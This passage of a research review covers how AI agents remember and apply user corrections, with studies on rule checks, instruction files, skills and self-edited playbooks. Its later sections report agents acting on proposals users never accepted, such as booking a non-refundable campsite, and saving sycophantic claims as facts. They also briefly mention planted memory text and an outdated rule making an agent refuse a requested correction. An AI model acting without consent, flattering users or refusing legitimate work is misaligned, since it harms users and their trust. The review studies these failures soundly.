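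6. **Validate the check.** The system invents three to nine examples in which the rule is followed, broken or irrelevant. A second model call labels them without seeing the intended answers, and then the check itself runs on them. If any label disagrees, the system revises the check, up to three times.
7. **Apply the rule.** At the start of each later turn, the system selects the relevant rules and shows them to the agent. It then runs the checks before an action, after the agent has produced a file, or just before the user sees the answer.
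8. **Request a revision.** If the work breaks a rule, the system can reject a proposed action or send the work back with the reason, up to three times for each user message in the main experiments. The agent can appeal once with evidence that the check was wrong.

A model would probably have to judge whether the agent followed the remark about temporary files, since the current version uses ordinary code only to check fields in a structured reply, explicit word limits and comparisons with a fixed value. The model would need a record of which files existed before the task to distinguish the agent's leftovers from the programmer's notes. Without that record, it should answer "unknown", which does not count as compliance but does not trigger a revision either, so the agent could still leave the files behind.

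Separate tests show where the process loses rules. On 192 prepared instructions, TellOnce rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task and accepted 113 of the 120 meant to last. The researchers had stated the intended scope in each instruction, so this test doesn't measure how well TellOnce handles remarks with no stated scope. In another test with 31 rules, TellOnce correctly declined to write checks for 19 that it couldn't check reliably from what it could observe. For eight of the other 12, it produced a check that passed every example. Many rules will therefore reach the agent only as text, without a check.

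Rule selection also gets harder as rules accumulate. The system selected 93.3% of the rules that applied to a task when it had 47 stored, and 80.0% when it had 497.

### Results with simulated users

The main experiments used two benchmarks. ClawArena has long scenarios in which the agent works with files that change along the way, and the part of MemoryArena used here consists of planning group trips. A model simulated three users with different preferences and corrected the agents during a learning phase. The researchers then froze each system's memory and gave it new tasks without further corrections.

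The table shows the percentage of questions where the agent broke at least one applicable preference, so lower is better. PGMem, a memory system that links facts about a user in a graph, was the best of the competitors.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce's selected rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
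| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

Full TellOnce had the lowest rate in every row. The column before it shows how much of the improvement came from the rules alone. For the two GPT models on ClawArena, well-written rules shown as text accounted for more than half of the improvement over PGMem, and checking added another 15 or 16 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, gained little from the text and nearly 16 points from the checks. On the trips, the text accounted for most of the improvement, and the checks added less than three points. Checking may matter most where agents read a rule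 and still break it often, as they did on ClawArena.

Even with checks, agents broke a preference in more than a third of the ClawArena questions. Results varied considerably between the three simulated users, especially for rules given as text.

A more serious concern is that one model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, wrote the rules, ran the model-based checks during the tasks and graded the results. The grader didn't know which system had produced an answer, but a checker and a grader built on the same model are likely to miss the same mistakes. An agent that revises its work until it passes the checks would then also tend to get good grades, even where a human user would disagree. Having people grade a sample of the results would show how much this matters.

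The researchers compared their simulated users with real people, using 790 moments from five AI researchers' work with agents. When the simulator issued a correction, the person had also done so 86% of the time, and it issued one in 95% of the moments when the person had. But its feedback expressed the preference behind the correction in only 67% of cases. Simulated corrections may therefore be well timed but differ in content from what a real user would want.

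Following the preferences had little effect on how well the agents did the tasks themselves. Full TellOnce scored at most 1.6 points lower than having no memory in five of the six settings, and slightly higher in the other. The researchers did not equalise computation, so the checks may also have made the work slower or more expensive.

On a third benchmark, SWE-Together, a model again played the user, but its feedback was about getting the code right rather than personal preferences. After learning from 60 coding tasks, TellOnce raised the quality score of the first version delivered on 49 new tasks from 36.4 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol. By the end of each conversation, Luna scored 58.2 with TellOnce and 57.6 without it, and Sol scored 68.2 with it and 62.8 without. The gains on first versions were small, and those are the better test of memory because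 the user hadn't yet commented on the new task. The comparison included no other memory system, so a simpler one might have done as well.

### Delivering the rule at the moment of decision

Forge Decision Context tries to solve the same problem by showing the agent a rule just before it applies. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) describe agents that receive the same correction at the start of every conversation. Their system groups successive corrections of the same behaviour and has a model rewrite them as one short command. It also learns from the agent's own failures, such as a tool call that works only on the second attempt.

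For each rule, the model then finds the point in the earlier session where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake, and this point becomes the rule's trigger. In later tasks, the system compares the work so far with the stored triggers after each tool call and adds a rule to the context when its trigger matches. It adds rules that always apply, such as formatting rules, at the start. For the temporary files, a sensible trigger would be the last successful test run, after which the agent would otherwise write its closing message.

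If two people have given conflicting rules, the system follows the preference of the person making the request. If that person hasn't expressed one, it follows the rule supported by more corrections. If neither rule has a majority, it applies neither.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor built a benchmark, DC-Bench, with 71 scenarios from financial analysis and customer support. In each scenario, the agent receives corrections while working on one company and must then apply them to another. The tools return fixed results, so every system sees the same evidence. A GPT-4 judge scored most of the requirements, and code checked others. The researchers ran each scenario five times with Claude Opus 4.7 and compared five systems of their own, each more elaborate than the one before.

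| System | What it adds | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 10% |
| Naive retrieval | Pieces of old sessions that resemble the request | 55% |
| Annotated retrieval | Labels showing which messages were corrections | 63% |
| Linked records | Links between people, corrections and tool results, with a search after each tool call | 70% |
| Self-assessment | Commands drawn from the agent's own failed tool calls | 82% |
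| Forge Decision Context | User corrections rewritten as commands, with triggers and rules for conflicts | 95% |

Forge Decision Context added about 159 tokens to each query, compared with 1,705 for naive retrieval, and scored between 93% and 97% on five other models. It outperformed naive retrieval most when the relevant correction was one of many (100% versus 21%) and when the lesson came from the agent's own failures (90% versus 10%). For 54 of the scenarios, the researchers also ran a test that left the original conversation in the context. Compliance was 69% with the conversation alone and 90% when they added Forge Decision Context, so the system did more than make old text available.

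There is reason for caution about the 95% score because the same team built the benchmark, all five systems and the scoring criteria, and adapted two of the competing methods. Developers who tune a system on their own benchmark will usually fit it to that benchmark, even unintentionally. Mem0 scored only 12% here, and the researchers acknowledge it might do better with different settings. An independent team would need to test the system on corrections its developers had never seen.

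The jump from 55% to 95% also can't be credited to timing because, as Vahdat and Vaezipoor point out, each system adds several things at once. The self-assessment system provides some evidence against timing as the main cause. It showed the agent its commands in every task, without waiting for a trigger, and the agent followed them reliably while often ignoring user corrections retrieved as ordinary text. Wording a lesson as a command may therefore explain much of the improvement. Adding a one-sentence reason to each command didn't help any model and sometimes lowered the score slightly. The researchers suggest that giving a reason encourages the model to reconsider whether to obey.

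### Would a reminder do as well as a check?

TellOnce and Forge Decision Context suggest different explanations for why an agent breaks a rule it has been given. If the agent loses track of the rule during a long task, it might skip the cleanup entirely, and showing it the rule again at the right moment should be enough. If the agent still has the rule in context but wrongly concludes that its work complies, it might delete the debugging script, miss the file of invented orders and report that the folder is clean. In that case, something other than the agent has to check the work.

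The decline that McMillan found within sessions fits the first explanation, as do the results of *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), which tested agents in a setting where reading certain records had a harmful consequence. For three of the five models, including one sentence in the rule that spelled out what the rule implied prevented a third to a half of the harmful reads. Attaching the same sentence to every record prevented most of them, but it also repeated the sentence many times, and repetition may have helped as much as timing.

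Other evidence favours checking. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to verify their work, using seven models. An instruction at the start raised the share of tasks solved by 3.3 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.9 on another. A reminder after each edit raised it by 3.5 and 3.6 points. Review by a separate model raised it by 5.9 to 9.5 points on the first benchmark and 3.9 to 6.6 on the second. But these experiments measured whether the code worked, not whether the agent followed a user's correction. An agent usually fails such a task because it has overlooked a bug, and a reminder to check doesn't show where the bug is.

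The TellOnce results leave the question open because a failed check also reminds the agent of the rule just before it finishes. When the system sends work back with the message that a debugging file remains, the agent learns of its mistake and sees the rule again. It also gets another attempt, which could help by itself.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving agents the same rules in the same words and varying only what happens just before they deliver the work:

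| What happens before delivery | What the agent gains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the rule it read at the start |
| A neutral invitation to revise | Another attempt |
| The rule again, with an invitation to revise | Another attempt and a timely reminder |
| A check, with the rule and the evidence if the work breaks it | Another attempt, a timely reminder and a judgment of the work |

If the reminder did as well as the check, timing would explain the benefit, and developers could do without a checker. If the check did clearly better, the checker's judgment would matter. The experiment should include rules that apply at different moments. A reminder before delivery comes too late for "never rewrite stored orders", so for such rules the reminder or the check would have to come before the action. People, or at least a model other than the checker, should grade the results.

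It would also have to be larger than the diagnostic with 29 checks. Researchers would need about 350 independent judgments in each of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% compliance. Testing the same few rules on more models would not be enough, because the results could still depend on one user's habits.

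## Improving instructions and workflows over repeated tasks

Someone who gives an agent the same job every week can learn whether a change to the instructions helped without collecting 350 judgments of its work, which few people will ever do. They run the job, note each correction, look for a recurring fault, change one thing to prevent it, and run the job again to compare. The hard part is choosing what to change, because different causes can produce the same mistake.

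| Cause of the recurring fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent lacks a fact that isn't in anything it reads | A line in the instruction file |
| The agent carries out a long procedure differently each time | A skill: a folder of instructions, often with scripts or templates, that the agent opens only for that kind of job |
| The agent has the rule and still breaks it | A test that ordinary code can run on the result |
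| The agent takes the right steps, but too late to affect the result | A change in the order of steps |

A test takes longer to write than a line of guidance, but it catches lapses that guidance alone would not prevent. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, cites ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into checks that run outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules only in the prompt.

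### A weekly report in four rounds

Suppose the web shop's programmer has an agent write a sales report every Monday. The table shows how many corrections the programmer makes in each round. All the numbers are invented.

| Round | Change since the last round | Refunds | Layout | Totals | Commentary | All corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | A line on how to count refunds | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
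| 3 | A skill with a template | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | A test of the totals before the commentary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first round, the agent subtracts each refund from the week of the original sale, while the accounts department subtracts it from the week it pays the refund. Neither the code nor the database shows which is right, so the programmer adds one line to the instruction file, and the refund mistakes stop.

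Layout is now the largest group, because the agent picks different columns and charts each week. Describing the layout in the instruction file would take up space in every session, so the programmer makes a skill with a template and the steps for filling it in.

Most of the mistakes that remain after the third round happen because the agent sometimes skips the skill's instruction to compare the totals with the payment company's figures, and then explains a fall in sales that never happened. Repeating the instruction might not help. The programmer instead writes a script that compares the totals, and splits the job so that the agent gets the request for commentary only after the script passes.

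Layout corrections rose from four to five in the second round even though nothing about the layout had changed, so a difference of one or two in a single week means little. The fall from 12 corrections to two is harder to dismiss, but there may have been little to report in the fourth week, or the programmer may have read the report less carefully.

### Whether instruction files help

Adding a line to an instruction file is the easiest remedy to try, and more than 60,000 public code projects have such a file. Three studies from 2026 tested how these files affect coding agents, and their results seem to conflict.

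*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how instruction files affected four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on real programming tasks. It compared runs without a file to runs with a model-generated file on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known ones. On the second set, it also tested files written by the projects' developers. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. Each of these changes could easily be due to chance, but the difference between developers' files and generated ones would rarely arise by chance. Generated files increased the cost of running the model by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

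The files did change how the agents worked. Agents used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the higher cost. Many of the files included a project overview, but this did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found instead that Codex worked faster and produced less output with these files. They had it redo 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without each project's file. With the file, the median running time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. The median total barely changed, because most tokens are input. The researchers checked 50 results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but did not test whether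 the code was correct.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) compared Claude Code and Codex working with no guidance file, with the whole file always in context, and with reference pages they could open when needed. The table shows how often their code passed hidden tests in 288 runs.

| Guidance | Claude Code (15 tasks) | Codex (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
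| Whole file always in context | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment was small, and Khatri estimates that it would have detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The tasks that agents nearly solved are more useful. In one, the code had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri found no near miss that the agent would have avoided by knowing a fact about the project, and concludes that the agents lacked skill in design and implementation.

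The file did affect how Claude Code worked on one project, where the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With a warning about this in its context, the agent ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in 34 minutes instead of 45. Khatri noticed this pattern only afterwards, and it comes from five tasks.

These results can all be true. A file can keep an agent away from slow tests, or get it to use the project's own tools, without helping it design a difficult fix. Whether the agent's effort rises or falls probably depends on what the file contains, since a warning about slow tests saves time and an instruction to test thoroughly takes more. The tasks also differed. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines and included only files that covered the project's purpose, structure and conventions.

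Khatri offers another explanation, that one study used Codex and the other Claude, and different tasks are borderline for each. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, and its costs rose too. The two studies don't disagree about correctness, because Lulla and colleagues did not measure it.

Hidden tests also check only whether code works, so they miss whether it follows the team's conventions, which is much of what people write these files for. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model write a detailed specification for each of the 138 tasks, so the agents had less to learn from the file than if the requests had been hurried. The line about refunds, for example, would look useless on a benchmark where every request already explained how to count them.

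There is less evidence on what to put in an instruction file. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) cites one experiment in which random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones, and another in which rules that named specific commands or paths accounted for most of the gains from skills. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026), Polandra, Higo and Kula had two models rebuild five small Python libraries from an instruction file alone, using all 31 combinations of five kinds of content. Including all five kinds did not reliably help. GPT-5.4 most often passed every test when the file contained steps for rebuilding the library. The smaller Gemma 4 never passed every test and did best with descriptions of the functions. Rebuilding a library from nothing is an unusual task, but the results are a reason not to assume that another team's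 file will work.

### Skills written by people and by agents

The evidence for skills is stronger. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skills that people had written or selected. Reviewers rejected skills that gave away the answer to a task, and the requests didn't specify which skill to use. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know more of the usual procedures.

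Tasks with the most comprehensive skills gained only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for tasks with compact skills and 21.5 for those with standard-length skills. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, and those with four or more gained 10.1. These figures compare different tasks, so the ones with long skills may have been harder to help with. Skills made the results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, for instance by prescribing an elaborate method where the agent would have used a simpler one that worked.

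For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before it attempted the task. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, compared with having no skill.

| Agent | Skills from people | Skills the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

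Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent so much effort writing skills that they had less left for the task, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded. The size of the loss is uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that agent-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark.

The people who wrote skills drew on experience with similar work, while the agents wrote theirs before trying the task, so the comparison also reflects a difference in experience. An agent that had failed at the task a few times might write a better skill.

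### Revising a skill after it fails

*Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillPlumber, a system that uses failed runs to find problems in an agent's skill. One model reads the record of a failed run, without seeing the test results, and labels each instruction in the skill as followed, not followed, or not relevant to anything that happened. Another model then uses the labels to look for the cause of the failure. An instruction that the agent followed may be wrong, while one it skipped may be right but unclear. An instruction that wasn't relevant to this run may still matter in another, so its irrelevance here isn't enough reason to delete it.

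In the paper's example, a skill includes an instruction to give the total in US dollars. The agent sees that every order is in euros, decides no conversion is necessary, and reports the total in euros. The instruction was correct, so rewriting the whole skill would be a mistake. SkillPlumber adds an instruction to convert the total even when all the orders share one currency.

The researchers allowed up to five revisions per task and tested each in a new run. SkillRevise, an earlier method, evaluates a failed run as a whole. The table shows how many of 207 tasks each model solved.

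| Model | No skill | Its own first skill | After SkillRevise | After SkillPlumber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 90 | 124 | 143 |
| Opus 4.8 | 85 | 90 | 128 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 71 | 105 | 134 |

Revision stopped as soon as a run passed, so some of these successes were luck. To find out how many, Tan and colleagues took the 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with its first skill and ran the final skills on them three more times. Even the unrevised skill solved seven of the 52 on average. SkillRevise had originally solved 17, but only 41% of those successes were repeated in the reruns, where it averaged 7.3, about the same as making no revisions. SkillPlumber had originally solved 24 and repeated 86% of them. A version without the labels repeated a similar share but had originally solved only 19.

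The same thing can happen with the weekly report. If the programmer edits the skill after a bad Monday report and the next one is fine, it might have been fine without the edit.

Tan and colleagues revised and tested each skill on the same task, using an automatic test to show when the skill had succeeded, so their results show that an agent can learn to repeat a task, but not that the skill would work on a new one. The skills partly carried over to other models. On the same 52 tasks, Opus 4.8 solved 9 with its own first skills, 17 with skills GPT-5.5 had revised, and 26 with skills it had revised itself.

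### Guidance that an agent edits after every task

Agents can also maintain general guidance for a range of tasks. The simplest way is to have the model rewrite the full text after each task, but the text loses detail because the model has to copy or restate every line it keeps. If each detail had a 98% chance of surviving a rewrite (a hypothetical figure), only about 36% of the details would remain after 50 rewrites (0.98⁵⁰).

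The loss can also be sudden. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet had built up 18,282 tokens of guidance and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the guidance to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no guidance.

Their own method, Agentic Context Engineering or ACE, keeps the guidance as a list of separate entries, which they call a playbook. It works in three steps:

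1. **Generate.** The agent attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. **Reflect.** A model studies the attempt and draws lessons from what worked and what failed.
3. **Curate.** A model turns the lessons into a few new or changed entries, and ordinary code merges them into the list.

Each entry has an identification number and counts of how often it has helped and harmed. A separate clean-up removes entries that repeat each other. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which builds on ACE, sums up the process in two equations. With θ for the weights, as before, they are

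P_{t+1} = Apply(P_t, Δ_t) and θ_{t+1} = θ_t

where P_t is the playbook after t tasks and Δ_t is the set of edits from the latest one. Any entry that the edits don't mention stays exactly as it was, and the weights never change. *SEAGym* (2026) gives examples of entries that ACE wrote, such as reading an output file back to check its format, or installing a missing tool before giving up on an approach.

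On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email, ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%. GEPA, a method that repeatedly improves a single prompt, reached 46.4% and needed 1,434 practice runs, compared with 357 for ACE. Even without the correct answers, ACE scored 57.2%, because the agent could see whether its code ran. A version of ACE with no separate reflection step and only one pass through the practice tasks reached 55.1%, so the reflection step and extra passes accounted for about a quarter of the gain.

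ACE depends on reliable feedback. When the model labelled terms in financial documents and updated its playbook without access to the correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. An agent that writes the weekly report doesn't have correct answers to check against either, but it could use the programmer's corrections and the test of the totals as feedback.

Newer results are mixed. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026) tested whether agents could work out a hidden rule and apply it to unseen cases. In one condition, ACE, GEPA and Dynamic Cheatsheet scored only 1.8 to 5.0 points above an agent that learned nothing. With a stronger model that learned from feedback alone, ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet reached about 78%. GEPA reached 58.8%, partly because it applied rules to many cases the rules didn't cover. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for different kinds of task to avoid this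 problem.

Researchers also disagree about how long the guidance should be. Zhang and colleagues argue that models do better with long, detailed text and can pick out what matters, but comprehensive skills performed poorly in SkillsBench. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) criticise ACE for letting its playbook become bloated. In their method, one agent improves the procedure that another uses to build the guidance, which ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. The method beat earlier ones by an average of 16.9% in relative terms. The right length therefore seems to depend on the task. An agent that operates unfamiliar apps may need pages of detail about each one, while some puzzles need only a single reusable rule, as Zhang and colleagues concede.

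### One practitioner's corrections loop

*I Built a Self-Improving AI Agent. Here Is What Made It Learn* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes a loop for a personal agent in daily use since October 2025. This is one person's account, and Jozefiak sells kits for building such a system. At first, Jozefiak ended every request with a paragraph about tone, format and where to save the result. Most corrections were a few words long, such as "Use plain text here."

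In the loop, a short program captures each correction, a set of text patterns sorts it into one of six kinds, and a nightly job assigns it to a store. Jozefiak had earlier tried adding more and more memory files, which didn't work, and now uses four stores. One holds working notes that fade with time, another holds accounts of what went wrong and why, a third has a separate file for each rule, and the last contains the few rules that load in every session.

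Every correction also becomes a card on a project board, where Jozefiak can dispute it, merge it with another or discard it. Jozefiak would build the board first if starting again, because a model that evaluates its own corrections without human review may infer a false lesson and then reinforce it. ACE has the same weakness when its feedback is poor.

Jozefiak reports 22 corrections in 30 days, and two recurring themes among them became rules that always load. Eighteen of the corrections came in the last seven days, which could mean that the system was catching more of them, or that the agent had more work or was doing worse. Jozefiak also reports a task success rate of 93.5% but gives no earlier figure for comparison. The account is useful as a design, but it doesn't show how much the agent improved.

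### Comparing work with and without the guidance

To measure improvement, someone has to run the same tasks with and without the accumulated guidance and keep everything else the same. Li and colleagues did this in SkillsBench, where only access to the skills differed. For the weekly report, the programmer could save the data from eight past weeks and have the agent write each report three times in each condition. The results might look like this (again, the numbers are invented):

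| Average per report | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a careful reviewer finds | 10 | 3 |
| Cost of running the model | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| Human interventions before the report is usable | 9 | 2 |
| Time the programmer spends | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |

The guidance adds 20 cents to the cost of each report and saves 23 minutes. If the programmer spent three hours writing it, it will have saved that much time after about eight weeks.

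Any one of these measures could mislead. The number of interventions also falls when a tired programmer stops reading closely, so the reviewer should count errors without knowing which version they have. A report may be excellent only because the programmer fixed it by hand, and a cheaper run may have skipped a check.

Some of the eight weeks should come after the last edit to the guidance, because the guidance will naturally suit the weeks that prompted it. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) applies this principle automatically, keeping a rewrite only if it scores better on tasks the agent did not learn from. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) sets a stricter test, with unseen cases, harder tasks and different games.

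Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a ten-point difference in pass rates takes 120 to 200 tasks, and that repeating the same few tasks hardly helps. A test on eight weekly reports can therefore detect only large effects, although counting the errors in each report gives more information than marking it pass or fail.

The programmer can also use the saved weeks to test which parts of the guidance are worth keeping, by removing one part, running the reports again, and leaving it out if nothing gets worse. This is worth doing when a new model comes out, because an instruction that once prevented mistakes may hold a later model back, as the rule to record only failures did with Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

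## Wrong, outdated and flattering memories

The programmer can test a line of guidance by removing it only if they know it is there. An agent that takes its own notes may add dozens of lines that nobody has read, and some of them will be wrong. A wrong answer in a conversation usually does its damage once. If the agent writes it down, it can return in any later session, without the doubts or circumstances that surrounded it the first time. In the web shop, this could happen in four ways:

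| What happened | What the agent writes down | What goes wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service failed one night, and the agent guessed that this was planned maintenance | "The payment service is down for maintenance at night" | The agent ignores a real fault |
| The programmer typed "skip the slow tests today" | "Skip the slow tests" | A broken checkout page reaches customers |
| Accounts needed old orders unchanged, but has since moved to another system | "Never rewrite stored orders" | The agent refuses a correction that accounts has asked for |
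| The programmer claimed that every customer lives in the shop's time zone, and the agent agreed | "All customers are in the shop's time zone" | Customers abroad get the wrong delivery dates |

In a later session, these notes look the same as correct ones, because each is a short, confident sentence. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that outsiders can also plant text that enters memory during an ordinary session and does harm much later.

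### How an ignored suggestion became a purchase

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces how one such note arose. In a simulated conversation, an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user neither agreed nor objected, and asked when their passport would expire. LangMem, a system that extracts memories from conversations, then stored the note "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks over celebrity-narrated editions" and cited a book the user had supposedly chosen.

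When the user later asked for another audiobook, this note was in the context, but nothing showed that the idea had come from the assistant. All four models tested followed the supposed preference without asking, and one wrote that it was acting "per your preference". Retrieval worked as intended. The error was made when the note was written, so a better search would only have retrieved it more reliably.

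The wrong narrator does little harm, but the same mistake can cost money. In another scenario, the assistant had offered to book campsites whenever one became available, and the user had never accepted. A later booking required a non-refundable $95 deposit. With their ordinary notes, three models asked before booking. When the researchers added the old offer to the notes, all three booked the site without asking. When the notes also said that the user had not accepted the offer, two of the three went back to asking.

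To find out how often this happens, the researchers wrote 160 scenarios with five versions each, for a total of 800 test cases. Depending on the version, the user accepts the assistant's proposal, ignores it, accepts it only in certain situations, accepts it and later changes it, or never receives it. The request that comes weeks or months later is the same in all five. In one scenario, the assistant offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free, and a colleague later invites the user to birthday drinks. The agent should accept at once only if the user agreed to that arrangement in general. The researchers spread the scenarios over 50 histories of 18 sessions each.

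They replayed these histories to two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each running on two models, and had a model inspect what the agents had saved. The agents had recorded 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals still in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user. The agents had not kept many of the ignored proposals, so the share of all ignored proposals recorded this way was lower. The last column multiplies the two before it.

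| Agent and model | Ignored proposals kept | Of those, recorded as confirmed | Of all ignored proposals, recorded as confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen3.8-Flash | 65% | 97% | 63% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek-Flash | 22% | 86% | 19% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen3.8-Flash | 41% | 98% | 40% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek-Flash | 29% | 100% | 29% |

With memory, the agents carried out proposals the user had ignored 4 to 14 percentage points more often than without it. They also asked 6 to 24 points less often about things the user had already agreed to, which is what people want from memory. Even the best combination both acted after acceptance and asked after silence in only 21% of matched pairs.

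Keeping the whole conversation in the context did not help much. In a separate test of this setup, four models handled between 3% and 14% of pairs correctly, so they often failed to use evidence that was in the context.

Silence is also harder to interpret in real life than in these scenarios. The researchers found 395 proposals by the assistant in a sample of real ChatGPT conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7% of them, carried on as though they had agreed to 41%, and ignored 24%. An agent that insisted on an explicit yes every time would be tiresome. A user who carries on has probably agreed to the immediate step, but that is weak evidence that they would agree to a rule that will apply for months.

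### Agreeing with the user, then remembering it

Sometimes the user did make the claim, but it is wrong. Language models tend to agree with people even against the evidence. This is called sycophancy, and training on people's approval can strengthen it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied persistent sycophancy, in which an agent writes down a claim it has accepted from the user and relies on it in later sessions.

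In one of their cases, a user insists that throwing things away is never right, and that the owner of a cluttered room should catalogue every item by a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this as the user's preference. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, but the agent's guide still tells the client to catalogue everything.

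The researchers ran 1,600 tasks like this on Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw with 16 models. Each task begins with a five-turn chat that contains the claim. They then wipe the conversation, keep the agent's notes, and ask three neutral questions in a fresh session. A separate model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on four measures: whether it sides with the claim, uses it in its reasoning, treats it as fact, and stretches it beyond its original meaning. A run fails on a measure if any of the three answers scores 3 or more. The follow-up failure rate is the average over the four measures.

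Across all models, this rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. Agents that had not saved the claim had no access to it, so the questions alone must have led them to answers that resembled it. The agents also chose what to save, and a model that is quick to agree might both save more claims and repeat more of them unprompted. But the difference was still 28.4 points between runs of the same task and 25.3 points within the same combination of model and agent, so the notes probably caused much of the difference.

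The clearest cases are those where the later questions were about a different subject, because the agent was less likely to arrive at the claim by itself. In these cases, the failure rate was 17.8% without a saved claim and 43.4% with one.

Agents often strengthened the user's claim when they saved it. In 38.8% of runs, the stored version had more authority than the user had given it, for example when a passing opinion became a settled trait. In 25.0%, the agent did not record that the claim came from the user. Whether an agent saved a claim also depended heavily on how the user presented it. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims presented as opinions and 74% of those presented as written notes.

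Newer models resisted more claims and saved fewer of them. Even so, the newest generation failed in 40.8% of runs with a saved claim, compared with 16.8% of runs without one.

The researchers tested remedies on a single model, MiniMax-M3:

| Condition | Follow-up failure, Hermes-Agent | Follow-up failure, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy, all runs | 35.3% | 36.5% |
| No remedy, only runs where the agent had not saved the claim | 30.0% | 32.6% |
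| Two requests to correct or delete the note | 29.9% | 30.9% |
| Weak warning before the agent could save the claim | 33.6% | 34.3% |
| Strong instruction not to save it | 29.3% | 29.9% |

The first two rows look close together because the first includes many runs in which the agent saved nothing. Hermes-Agent saved the claim in 22.8% of runs. If f is the failure rate in those runs, then

0.353 = 0.772 × 0.300 + 0.228 × f

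which gives f ≈ 0.53. A saved claim therefore went with failure in about 53% of runs, compared with 30% otherwise. The same calculation gives about 49% for OpenClaw.

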